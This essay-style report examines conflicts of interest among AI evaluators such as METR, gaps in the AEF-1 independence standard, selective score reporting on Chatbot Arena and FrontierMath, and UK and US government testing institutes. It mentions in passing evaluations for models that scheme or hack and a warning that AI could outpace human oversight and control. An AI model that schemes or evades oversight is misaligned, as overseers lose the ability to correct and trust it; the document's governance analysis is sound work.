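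It matters who runs the tests because local evaluators may notice mistakes that others miss. In the same exercise, the automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute took part. A Kenyan team with its own access to the models could have tried different graders on the Kiswahili answers. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint test get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work.

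Cheaper methods would help some of these organisations. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes research on Stanford's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models in which using 100 to 200 times less computing left the ranking of models almost unchanged. A university that only wants to know which of ten models handles Kiswahili best could use such a shortcut. The shortcut wouldn't help much with finding rare dangerous failures, which takes thousands of trials.

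Evaluators need lasting support for those, and for repeated tests of new models. Adan and colleagues call for multi-year funding, dedicated computing power and control over what to test. A pooled fund or levy could reserve a fixed share for this. If the fund bought computing time itself, instead of passing on developers' credits, an evaluator in Nairobi could publish an unflattering result without risking its access to the computing time it needs for the next test.

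## Jobs, shareholdings and the need to be invited back

An evaluator that refuses every fee can still have reasons to please a developer. One of its researchers may hope to work for the developer, another may be married to someone who already does, and the organisation will want access to the next model. MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* (2025) tells staff to avoid or mitigate perceived conflicts as well as real ones. Perceptions matter a lot in AI evaluation because readers who haven't seen the redacted evidence must decide whether to trust the evaluators who have.

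### What AEF-1 asks about independence

AEF-1 includes a checklist for evaluators to fill in. METR contributed to the standard, so evaluators helped write the rules they now apply to themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum counts METR's *Frontier Risk Report* and a Transluce evaluation on mental health among the standard's early uses.

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman examined the clauses on independence in December 2026 and found most of them too narrow (*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*). They cover four subjects:

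- **Control.** Under section 2.2, the company being tested must not have exercised organisational or financial control over the evaluator. A developer's own subsidiary would fail this condition, but the clause doesn't mention control by a competitor.
- **Disclosure.** Under section 2.4, the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. This includes any stake that a competitor holds in the evaluator.
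- **Staff.** The checklist asks whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the company or a direct competitor.
- **Family.** The standard deals with shares held directly by a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependant.

Evaluators who use AEF-1 report the conditions they worked under, including their access. But each report covers a single evaluation, and Bak-Coleman argues that the standard can't stop an evaluator from worrying about access to the next model.

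He illustrates the gaps with a story about a brother and sister who found an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluation organisation with funding from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. He writes a favourable report and accepts the job. No specific question on the checklist would reveal any of this.

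The general duty to disclose relevant conflicts would arguably require disclosing the job offer, since any honest reader of section 2.4 would consider it relevant. But people filling in a checklist tend to answer the questions in front of them, and a specific question is much harder to overlook or explain away than a general duty.

### METR's "reasonable person" test

METR's own policy uses a test rather than a list of forbidden ties. Staff write down every detail of a potential conflict and what the person concerned contributed to the assessment, then ask whether a reasonable person outside METR who read all this would have "materially less trust in the assessment". *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes the test and accepts it as a fair description of independence. METR says it mitigates conflicts where possible and discloses the rest in its reports.

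This test can catch ties that nobody thought to list, such as a close friendship with the engineer whose work is under review. It also rightly takes into account what the person did, since a researcher who hopes to join Anthropic does little harm by formatting METR's charts but could do a lot by drafting its conclusions.

The weakness is that METR's staff have to guess what an outsider would think. They know their colleagues are honest, and having friends at Anthropic or OpenAI is normal in their circle. A retired judge or a trade unionist might react very differently. METR could find out by showing anonymised descriptions of real conflicts to a small panel of such people before each major assessment. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the blogger SE Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly, which would cost more but be more credible.

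### Job talks, former employers and a rival's investment

Bak-Coleman supports his critique with real cases, and they differ a good deal in seriousness.

The most serious case is METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic, where one evaluator had been in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR correctly answered "No" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment, and it disclosed the talks in the same report. The case therefore shows a gap in AEF-1 more than any concealment by METR. But disclosure doesn't remove the evaluator's reason to please Anthropic, and METR could have avoided the problem by moving that person to other work.

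It is hard to say which way the talks might have biased the result. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That finding would alarm many legislators but probably please investors in a company preparing to sell shares. METR also wrote in the accompanying review that Anthropic's models might already have crossed a warning threshold. A candidate trying to impress the company would have had reason to leave that out.

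Another case is Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and is listed on its website among the technical staff. Bak-Coleman points out that the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, credits Cunningham for work on evaluations and infrastructure, while its AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his old job. He had moved by September 2025 and the report came out the following May, so his employment at OpenAI was recent. It doesn't follow that he favoured OpenAI. Former employees may keep shares and friends at a company, or they may have left because they disliked how it was run. Readers could have taken either possibility into account if the checklist had covered past jobs.

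Luke Hewitt's case is weaker. Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on whether AI could persuade people, and OpenAI listed him as a contributor to GPT-4o's system card. He later co-wrote Transluce's mental health report, which tested GPT-4o among other things. He was evaluating a model he had once helped OpenAI assess, but on a different subject, so one sentence of disclosure would have been enough.

An evaluator may be partly owned by a competitor of the lab it assesses. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its four embedded assessors. If Anthropic still holds its stake, it partly owns a company with access to the inner workings of its main rival's models. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but wouldn't bar the arrangement.

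This conflict is most likely to harm OpenAI, which chose Goodfire even though the investment was public. Goodfire's main role is to help OpenAI's researchers, so it has less opportunity than METR or Apollo to damage OpenAI with a harsh assessment. A small stake would give Anthropic little influence, and Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the announcements don't say whether Anthropic has any control. The gap in the standard is more worrying than this case, because section 2.2 would allow an evaluator fully controlled by Anthropic to assess OpenAI. The Forum's later open letter is stricter and says no frontier company should own or govern an embedded evaluator.

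### How journals and auditors handle the same ties

Scientific journals mostly rely on disclosure, which covers past interests as well as current ones. *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, treats an interest as relevant if it existed within the 48 months before an author submitted the paper. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology go further when they write guidelines for doctors. If a panel member has ties to a company whose product competes with one the guideline covers, they can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

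In the United States, financial auditors can't own any shares in a company whose accounts they audit. The accounting profession's code requires auditors who discuss taking a job with a client to tell their firm promptly and leave that client's audit while the talks last. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the collapse of Enron, adds a cooling-off period, which generally bars a firm from auditing a company if the company's finance chief worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year.

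| Tie | AEF-1 | A stricter rule elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| A job at the company that ended two years ago | No specific question | *PNAS* authors disclose it |
| Talks about a future job there | No specific question | US auditors report the talks and leave the audit |
| A competitor's stake in the evaluator | Disclose | Heart-guideline panellists with ties to a competitor can't vote |
| A sister who runs the company's finances | No specific question | US auditors with such a sister can't work on the audit |

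AI evaluators have adopted some of these rules voluntarily. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) requires anyone with a financial interest in a company to recuse themselves from its evaluation. Apollo charges developers for its work but refuses grants or investments from them. Anthropic likewise said in its October criteria that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. OpenAI's embedded pilots include cooling-off periods, although these protect OpenAI's secrets as well as the assessors' independence.

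The published rules cover the shares that evaluators own more fully than the jobs they hope to get. An Apollo researcher who owns $1,000 of OpenAI shares would presumably have to step aside, while one who hopes for a job there that comes with $1 million in shares might not. METR reduces the temptation to seek such jobs by offering base salaries that it says are competitive with those at the top AI companies. But developers also pay in shares, which can be worth far more than a salary when a company is growing fast.

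### The shortage of experts

The usual reply to such criticism is that there aren't enough qualified people to be choosy. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), AI companies and safety officials say that AI research has always been a small, close-knit field and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. They are right. Someone who has helped train a large model knows which records the company keeps, which of its tests tend to break, and which answers from former colleagues sound evasive. An evaluator that rejected everyone who had worked at a developer in the past four years would be more independent but much easier to fool.

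The shortage is a good argument against sweeping bans, but not against disclosure, which takes almost no effort. It also doesn't justify letting someone in job talks with a developer help evaluate it, unless nobody else can do the work. METR has about 35 employees, so it can usually assign someone else.

Disclosing a conflict helps readers judge a result for themselves, but they can't easily tell from "one evaluator was in job talks" whether to trust an estimate a little less or ignore it. They also need to know what the person did and whether somebody without a conflict checked it. As part of its test, METR already asks staff to write down what the conflicted person contributed, and it could publish that description alongside the conflict.

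The heart-guideline rule is a good model for a field with few experts. A former OpenAI engineer could explain OpenAI's systems to the team and suggest where to look, while colleagues without such ties decided what the evidence meant and wrote the conclusions. Evaluators should follow the accountants on job talks and take the person off the assessment until the talks end. Long bans on joining a developer afterwards would be harder to justify, because they might discourage good researchers from becoming evaluators. A ban of six months or a year, limited to the company they last assessed, would probably be enough to make a job offer during an assessment less tempting.

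### Spouses, friends and donors

People can't be expected to end friendships or marriages for the sake of an assessment. METR has acknowledged, in a passage Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. It was also working from a shared research centre that hosted some of those employees. Gyges goes too far in arguing that an accountant with similar ties to a client would have to step aside. American audit rules cover certain relatives and partners specifically, but leave friendships to a general test of whether a reasonable investor who knew the facts would doubt the auditor's impartiality.

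One of the lead outside investigators of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety expert. The marriage drew attention in September 2026, when Christiano had just joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson told Curi that he joined after the investigation had ended, which addresses the most obvious concern. But if job talks can create a conflict before the job begins, so can talks about a board seat, so a full disclosure would also say when those talks began.

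Donors are further removed from the work, but they can have much more money at stake. Coefficient Giving, which supplies nearly all of Epoch AI's published donations, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic, according to Gyges. METR's link is less direct. Coefficient Giving funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and that programme gave METR a $10 million grant. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving always meant the money for METR but admits having no proof.

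Bak-Coleman expects defenders to answer that some billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. The donor then no longer profits personally, but the charity still has a financial interest in the developer. Suppose a charity holds $1 billion of a developer's shares and a damning report cuts their value by 5%. The charity loses $50 million that it could have given away, perhaps partly to the evaluator that wrote the report. Nobody has shown that a donor has pressed an evaluator to go easy on a company for this reason, and many of these donors support evaluators because they fear AI. But Bak-Coleman is right that AEF-1 should cover donors' holdings. Evaluators could ask anyone who supplies more than, say, 5% of their income to disclose any shares in AI developers, and publish the answers.

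### Getting access again

Even an evaluator whose staff own no shares and want no other job needs the company to invite it back. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) complains that AI safety claims rely entirely on tests by the companies or by outsiders they select. That is close to true for unreleased models and internal records, but too strong for public models, which anyone can test.

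This dependence may affect the most idealistic evaluators most. A researcher who believes that advanced AI might kill everyone, and that being inside the company is the best way to get a warning, has a lot more to lose than one who cares mainly about money and can find another client. Softening one paragraph may seem justified if it means seeing the next model, and the same reasoning will apply again next year.

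METR's experience with Anthropic is the best evidence that an evaluator can criticise a developer without losing access. After METR faulted the February risk report, Anthropic gave it far more information for the next review, and in October announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access".

This case may not generalise. Anthropic had publicly promised to bring in evaluators and named METR as an example, so dropping METR after a critical report would have been embarrassing. METR did not conclude in either review that the risk from Anthropic's models was high, so nobody knows how Anthropic would have reacted to that finding. An evaluator that lost access without an announcement might also be unable to say why, if its contract kept the terms confidential.

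Developers could reduce the pressure by granting access for two or three years at a time and promising to publish the reason if they end it early. The evaluator would still have to think about renewal, but not before every report.

Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. It could make METR less dependent by guaranteeing METR's free tokens for the same two or three years.

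### Effective altruism and other leanings

Some of the sharpest attacks on evaluators are political. Curi reported that critics had singled out some evaluators, including individuals at METR, for close ties to effective altruism and to the companies they would be policing. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and its donors have spent heavily on preventing AI catastrophes. Some White House officials and AI executives also saw existing evaluation groups as too close to the top companies.

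Bak-Coleman presents Page Hedley's career as typical. Hedley advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, worked at a university centre with effective altruist funding and at a philanthropy from the same movement, and now runs Guidelight, a member of the AI Evaluator Forum. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if oil companies, a charity with oil money and a group that inspects oil companies were linked in a similar way. Most would surely be suspicious. But effective altruist donors have funded many people who want to slow AI, while oil investors seldom fund people who want to slow oil production. These donors may have an interest in Anthropic's success and also sincerely fear what it is building.

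The two complaints point to different biases. Ties to the companies might make an evaluator too lenient, while a belief that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe might make it too alarmed. An evaluator could have both biases, for instance by exaggerating the dangers of AI in general while trusting the company that talks most about safety.

Shared beliefs probably affect what evaluators test for more than what they report. People who worry about losing control of AI will test for that before fraud or discrimination. METR's results show less sign of alarmism. Although an alarmist could have presented the same evidence as much more worrying, METR twice judged in 2026 that the catastrophic risk it had reviewed at Anthropic was low, and it played down how far GPT-5.6 Sol was ahead of other models.

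*The AI Eval Political Economy*, written around the release of OpenAI's o1, identifies a more awkward problem. The same donors often fund both evaluators and the groups lobbying governments to require evaluations, so opponents can portray a safety proposal as a way to create work for its backers' friends. Something similar happened to Dan Hendrycks, who helped draft SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, while involved with Gray Swan, a company that sells AI testing. His conflict was eventually resolved, but the essay argues that it had already reduced political support for the bill.

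The essay also argues that frightening results suit developers, because a model that can scheme or hack sounds powerful. A worried evaluator and a developer's sales department may therefore both want dramatic headlines. Making the evaluator independent of the company wouldn't correct that bias, although adding a second evaluator with a different outlook might.

It proposes making evaluators ordinary businesses with less of a mission, and letting governments and civil society commission their work. This would separate testing from lobbying, but businesses have their own reasons to lobby. Avani Desai's *Schellman CEO* (2026), an opinion article about a "giant loophole" in the White House's agreement with AI companies, discloses that her firm sells the kind of accredited assurance she discusses. Stricter auditing requirements could bring it customers. Accenture, which Anthropic has chosen as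 an evaluator alongside METR, is a consulting company that helps businesses adopt AI, so it would lose work if those businesses became afraid of AI. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models, which would make direct competitors the evaluators.

Anyone who knows enough to evaluate a frontier model probably has opinions about AI, so choosing evaluators with different leanings and giving them the same records would be more practical than looking for neutral ones. Before they start, each could write down which findings would change its mind. If METR and Accenture then both concluded that Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents was inadequate, it would be hard for critics to attribute that conclusion to effective altruism or for Anthropic to attribute it to a fear of AI.

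## Private testing and selective results on shared benchmarks

An evaluator with no shares, friends or job prospects at a developer can still publish a misleading result if the developer decides which scores the public sees. The risk is greatest on shared benchmarks, the common tests on which many developers compare their models, because a leaderboard looks complete even when scores have been left out. Singapore's assurance sandbox keeps all its scores private, so nobody can mistake them for a full record.

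A benchmark can mislead even when every score on it is accurate. A developer might privately test ten versions of a model and publish only the best score. It might see the questions beforehand and train its model on similar ones. Or it might help write the test and steer it towards subjects its models are good at. Readers will then overrate the model because they assume its rivals were tested on the same terms.

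### Why the best of ten scores is too high

Every score depends partly on luck, and the standard error measures roughly how much. Suppose ten versions of a model all have a true score of 1,200, and the test has a standard error of 10 points. Any one version is as likely to score too high as too low. But the highest of the ten scores will be too high unless all ten are too low, which happens about once in a thousand times.

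If the errors follow the usual bell curve, the best of ten scores lies on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value:

expected best score = 1,200 + 1.54 × 10 ≈ 1,215

The developer gains about 15 points without improving anything. The gain depends on how many versions it tests and how noisy the test is:

| Equally good versions tested | Average gain, standard error 10 | Average gain, standard error 5 |
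|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 15 | 8 |
| 27 | 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 22 | 11 |

Most of the gain from testing extra versions privately comes from the first few. Collecting more results reduces this gain, because quadrupling the number of results halves the standard error.

In practice the versions also differ in quality, which raises the best score further. That part of the gain would probably persist if the chosen version took the same test again, but the version may not do better at anything else.

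### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one. A model 15 points ahead of another should win about 52% of their contests, and one 100 points ahead about 64%.

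Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that the operators let some developers test many versions privately and publish only the best one's score. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, ten from Google, one from the start-up Reka and none from academic laboratories. Meta tested its versions just before it released Llama 4. It also had 16 versions on the site's leaderboard for image tasks, for a total of 43.

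Private tests also give developers data, because each contest can supply a real user's prompt. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. They also trained one model without any of the site's data and another on a mixture that was 70% site data. On a related test, ArenaHard, the first model won 23.5% of contests and the second won 49.9%.

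LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings closely match the site's. But two tests can rank existing models alike and still respond differently to the same training, so the experiment shows that the data can help, but not how much they would help on the real site.

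### How much private testing raised scores

The best-known estimate, that testing ten versions adds about 100 points, is unreliable. It comes from a simulation by Singh and colleagues, whose paper elsewhere gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 versions, even though testing more versions should produce a larger gain. LMArena pointed out that the result depends on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers chose. LMArena's own estimate was a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

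Luck alone would produce LMArena's figure if the standard error were about five points. To gain 100 points by testing ten versions, a developer would need scores with a spread of about 65 points, so the versions would have to differ greatly in quality.

As an experiment, Singh and colleagues also entered the same model on the site twice without telling the operators. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied, correctly, that the difference was within the margin of error, but that doesn't refute the criticism. The margins of roughly 21 points imply a standard error of about 11, if they are the usual 95% intervals. A developer that could publish the higher of two such scores would gain about six points on average from luck, which might be enough to overtake a rival or two.

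The researchers then entered two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models in between. Some of that gap probably reflects a real difference between the versions. So private testing seems to help developers mainly by letting them find the version that Arena's voters like best, and to a lesser extent through luck.

LMArena denied favouring anyone. It said its policy had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for. It had tested nine unreleased models in 2025 for Cohere, a smaller developer, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI. An open policy still favours developers that know about it and have many versions to test, and Singh and colleagues suspected that the academic laboratories didn't know about it.

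Eight of the 13 researchers worked for Cohere or its research arm, which competes with the companies they criticised. They disclosed that some of them had entered models on the site. These conflicts of interest are a reason to check their interpretation carefully, but in its reply LMArena didn't dispute the count of Meta's private versions.

### Arena's present rules and owners

Developers may still test several versions privately, and only they receive the results. In its 2025 reply, LMArena promised to mark a released model's score as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Under the broader rule now in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, any model tested anonymously before release carries a "preliminary" label until enough new votes come in.

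New votes are a good way to correct for luck, because a version's luck with the first voters doesn't carry over to the next ones. But if Arena keeps the old votes in the calculation, adding 3,000 new votes to 3,000 lucky ones will only halve the error. Readers also can't learn from the new votes how many versions the developer tried.

Singh and colleagues had complained that the model on the leaderboard might not be the one customers could use. Arena now also requires a developer that wants a score at launch through early access to confirm in writing that the two are identical, and it removes the model if they differ. But developers still receive conversation data from their private tests, so those that test the most learn the most about Arena's users.

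Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now a company that sells evaluations to the developers it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that this service reached $100 million in annualised revenue within eight months. In October 2026 investors led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

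When LMArena launched its evaluation service, it promised in *AI Evaluations* to judge all public models by the same method regardless of any commercial interest. Outsiders can partly check this because LMArena publishes its ranking code and some of its data, but they can't check how many private versions each customer tested. LMArena also has a new reason not to limit private tests, because developers pay it to evaluate their models. It could reassure readers by publishing how many private versions each developer tested and which developers are customers.

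### FrontierMath and OpenAI

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. A computer can check the answers, so scores don't depend on voters' tastes, but a developer who has seen the answers has an advantage.

OpenAI commissioned 300 of the FrontierMath problems and owns them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a planned set of 50, which Epoch AI would keep to itself. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI also contributed technical expertise to developing the benchmark, though nothing suggests that it picked problems to suit its models.

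Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to tell the public that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but got permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model that December. When it disclosed the funding, it didn't explain who owned the problems or who could see them. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about OpenAI's role, although the contract would have allowed Epoch AI to tell them that an AI company was paying. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, most believed that only Epoch AI would use their work.

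OpenAI said o3 had solved over 25% of the FrontierMath problems, when other models solved less than 2%. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the figure but said that Epoch AI "can't vouch for it" until it had tested o3 on the held-out problems. In a reply to the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the material. A written agreement would have been better, but a company that did not train on the problems could still use them to choose between versions of a model. This would give it the same advantage as a developer with many private entries on Arena.

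In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the released version of OpenAI's o3 model, which scored about 10%. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* notes that this doesn't show OpenAI lied. The model tested in December had used more computing power, Epoch AI had since updated the problems, and OpenAI had also published a lower result that matched Epoch AI's. The difference is better evidence that a score means little unless readers know the exact model and settings used.

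The held-out set was a sensible safeguard, but it had only 50 problems. If a model can solve a quarter of all such problems, its score on 50 of them has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Epoch AI could detect large-scale memorisation with this set but could easily miss a modest advantage. OpenAI was also due to receive the 50 problem statements, so it could in principle have worked out the solutions.

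Epoch AI has since committed to disclosing its sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry, and it reports that it invests some of its own funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. According to its *FrontierMath* page, it offers paid access on uniform terms, with no exclusive deals, to the programs that check solutions to a newer collection of unsolved problems. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the original benchmark, as Epoch AI states on the results page.

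### Registration, full publication and equal limits

A developer could register a test in advance by recording which model it will test, with what settings, and which results it will report. Medical researchers register clinical trials partly so that companies can't hide failed trials. Arena already does something similar for public models. It announces each model, doesn't let anyone stop the test once it starts, and publishes the score. But a developer can still withdraw an unreleased model partway through the test.

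Singh and colleagues would go further and have Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions. This would end selective reporting, but developers would object to revealing products they had abandoned. When a developer releases a model, Arena could instead publish how many versions the developer tested and the range of their scores. A reader who knew that a company had tried 27 similar versions could discount the released version's score.

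They also suggest limiting private entries, for instance to three at a time for each developer. In the calculation above, cutting 27 entries to three would reduce the gain from luck from 20 points to eight. But a developer could test three versions a month and still reach 27 in nine months, so the limit should cover all the versions tested before a release. This would also stop the largest developers from collecting so much more data than everyone else.

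### Sealed test data

Another remedy is to hide the test questions from all developers. The AI Technology Evaluation programme, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched in July 2026, works this way. An organisation supplies an unpublished dataset and a task. Developers submit models, and NIST runs them in an isolated environment and scores them all in the same way. The organisation learns how leading models perform on its problem without publishing its data, which would suit a hospital, for example.

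NIST (2026) plans to publish each model's scores with measures of uncertainty, which should let readers see when a lead is too small to matter. Its programme started with three tests and results from a single model. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the tests involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. The programme accepts very few additions in its first phase, though NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks.

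Sealing test data works best if the developer hands over the model to be run where the data is held. When an evaluator instead sends questions to a model on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to keep a copy of the questions. But frontier developers guard their models' weights closely, so they may be less willing than others to hand a model over. NIST would also need to stop companies from competing on datasets they supplied.

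Keeping test questions secret doesn't stop developers from selecting their best results. A developer that can submit 20 versions of a model and see each score can still release the one with the luckiest score. NIST's road map sets no limit on entries, and adding one would strengthen the programme.

### Wrong answers and wrong measures

Sealed data can contain mistakes, and secrecy makes them harder for outsiders to find. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. Epoch AI checked them and released a new version in June that corrected 135 problems and removed 12. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the new version addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Developers had been comparing models on a test with many faulty questions for well over a year. Independent experts should check a sample of any sealed test before anyone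 relies on it.

A test can also measure the wrong thing even if all its answers are correct. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that leaderboards like Arena's measure how persuasive typical users find an answer, rather than how well a model performs in long tasks with real consequences. This is a little too harsh, since voters can often tell whether code works or a translation reads well. But few of them will check a confident answer about drug doses, so they may prefer a pleasant wrong answer to a blunt correct one. Publishing every private run would make such a ranking fairer to developers but no more useful to a hospital. Arena has also begun to measure factual accuracy and performance on agents' tasks, which should help buyers whose work resembles those tasks.

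## Government testing institutes and the licensing of private evaluators

Arena can drop a developer that breaks its rules, and METR can tell the public what it wasn't allowed to see, but neither can make a company open its records. A government could pass a law requiring companies to do so, then test the models itself or decide which private evaluators are fit to test them. So far, the British and American governments have mostly relied on developers' consent, as private evaluators do.

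### The British and American institutes

The UK AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside a government department, not a regulator. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it can't legally compel companies to share their models unless legislation gives it that power. It has nonetheless found dozens of vulnerabilities since November 2023 by testing models before release. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use its free testing software, Inspect.

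The American centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up after a 2023 executive order by President Biden. In August 2024 it signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI. These provided for access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Under President Trump it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and then, in 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The latest name uses Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

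Both institutes are publicly funded, so neither needs fees from developers. But the American centre gets only $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In six months, METR raised commitments worth seven times the American centre's annual budget. In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for its institute.

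### The agreements of May 2026

In May 2026 the American centre announced voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which build on earlier voluntary agreements. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that the centre will test the companies' models in classified environments before release, and will study versions with reduced or no safeguards.

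In classified testing, a government weapons expert can compare a model's answer with secret knowledge that METR's staff don't have, and so judge whether the answer would help an attacker. But the public may never learn the result.

Microsoft signed agreements with the US and British governments. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, it says it will work with the US on datasets and procedures for adversarial testing, and with Britain on ways to evaluate dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Its engineers know a lot about how AI systems fail, so their help will probably improve the tests. But a developer that helps write a test also knows what is in it, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath, so each institute should keep some tests that no developer has seen.

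The US government's tests of AI models are voluntary, and their rules are hard to examine. An executive order in June 2026 created a 30-day window for reviewing new models, but companies can decline to take part and the government can't block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). In August the White House finished a framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026), but a month later it still hadn't released the document (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

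The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why. Earlier in the year, the centre had examined a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and concluded that it fell short on accuracy, security and cost. That conclusion may well be true, but it was also welcome to an administration that wants American companies to lead. Readers could trust it more if the centre reported on American models in the same way.

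### Seventeen days without new American models

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until American agencies had finished their reviews. The stated reason was to make sure US systems were secure before foreign partners received the models (Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026)). Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) noted that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

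The administration soon relented, as The Straits Times reported on 12 October in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is long given that testers sometimes get less than a week with a model before its launch.

Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. This would help with finished products, though a developer might launch later there than elsewhere. It would do little about models that an American company uses only inside its own offices, where British inspectors have no authority. Only the developer's home government can reliably require access to those models, and in this case that government had asked for the delay.

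### Answering to governments that promote AI

A government testing institute that takes no money from developers still answers to the government. Two former American officials told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, described a plan to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would work under Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

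A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Some outsiders think the move could bring the centre more influence and money, but critics fear that officials will tone down findings to suit the industry. The centre is badly placed to resist. Its director was fired within days of being hired in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute now fills in. Nobody has shown that an official altered a finding, but the centre publishes nothing, so outsiders would struggle to notice.

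The British government also has conflicts of interest. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced the institute's extra money alongside £60 million for a fund that invests directly in British AI companies. If one of them builds a frontier model, a government institute will be testing a company the government partly owns. The same package includes a new biosecurity laboratory, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for their models. The credits don't go to the institute, but they give ministers a reason to stay on good terms with both companies.

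So far the institute has been willing to give its government bad news. In late November its directors warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they stressed how uncertain this was. Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. He also proposed four principles for AI. One was that independent experts, possibly working inside the companies, should check how developers manage risks. Committee member Liam Byrne published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

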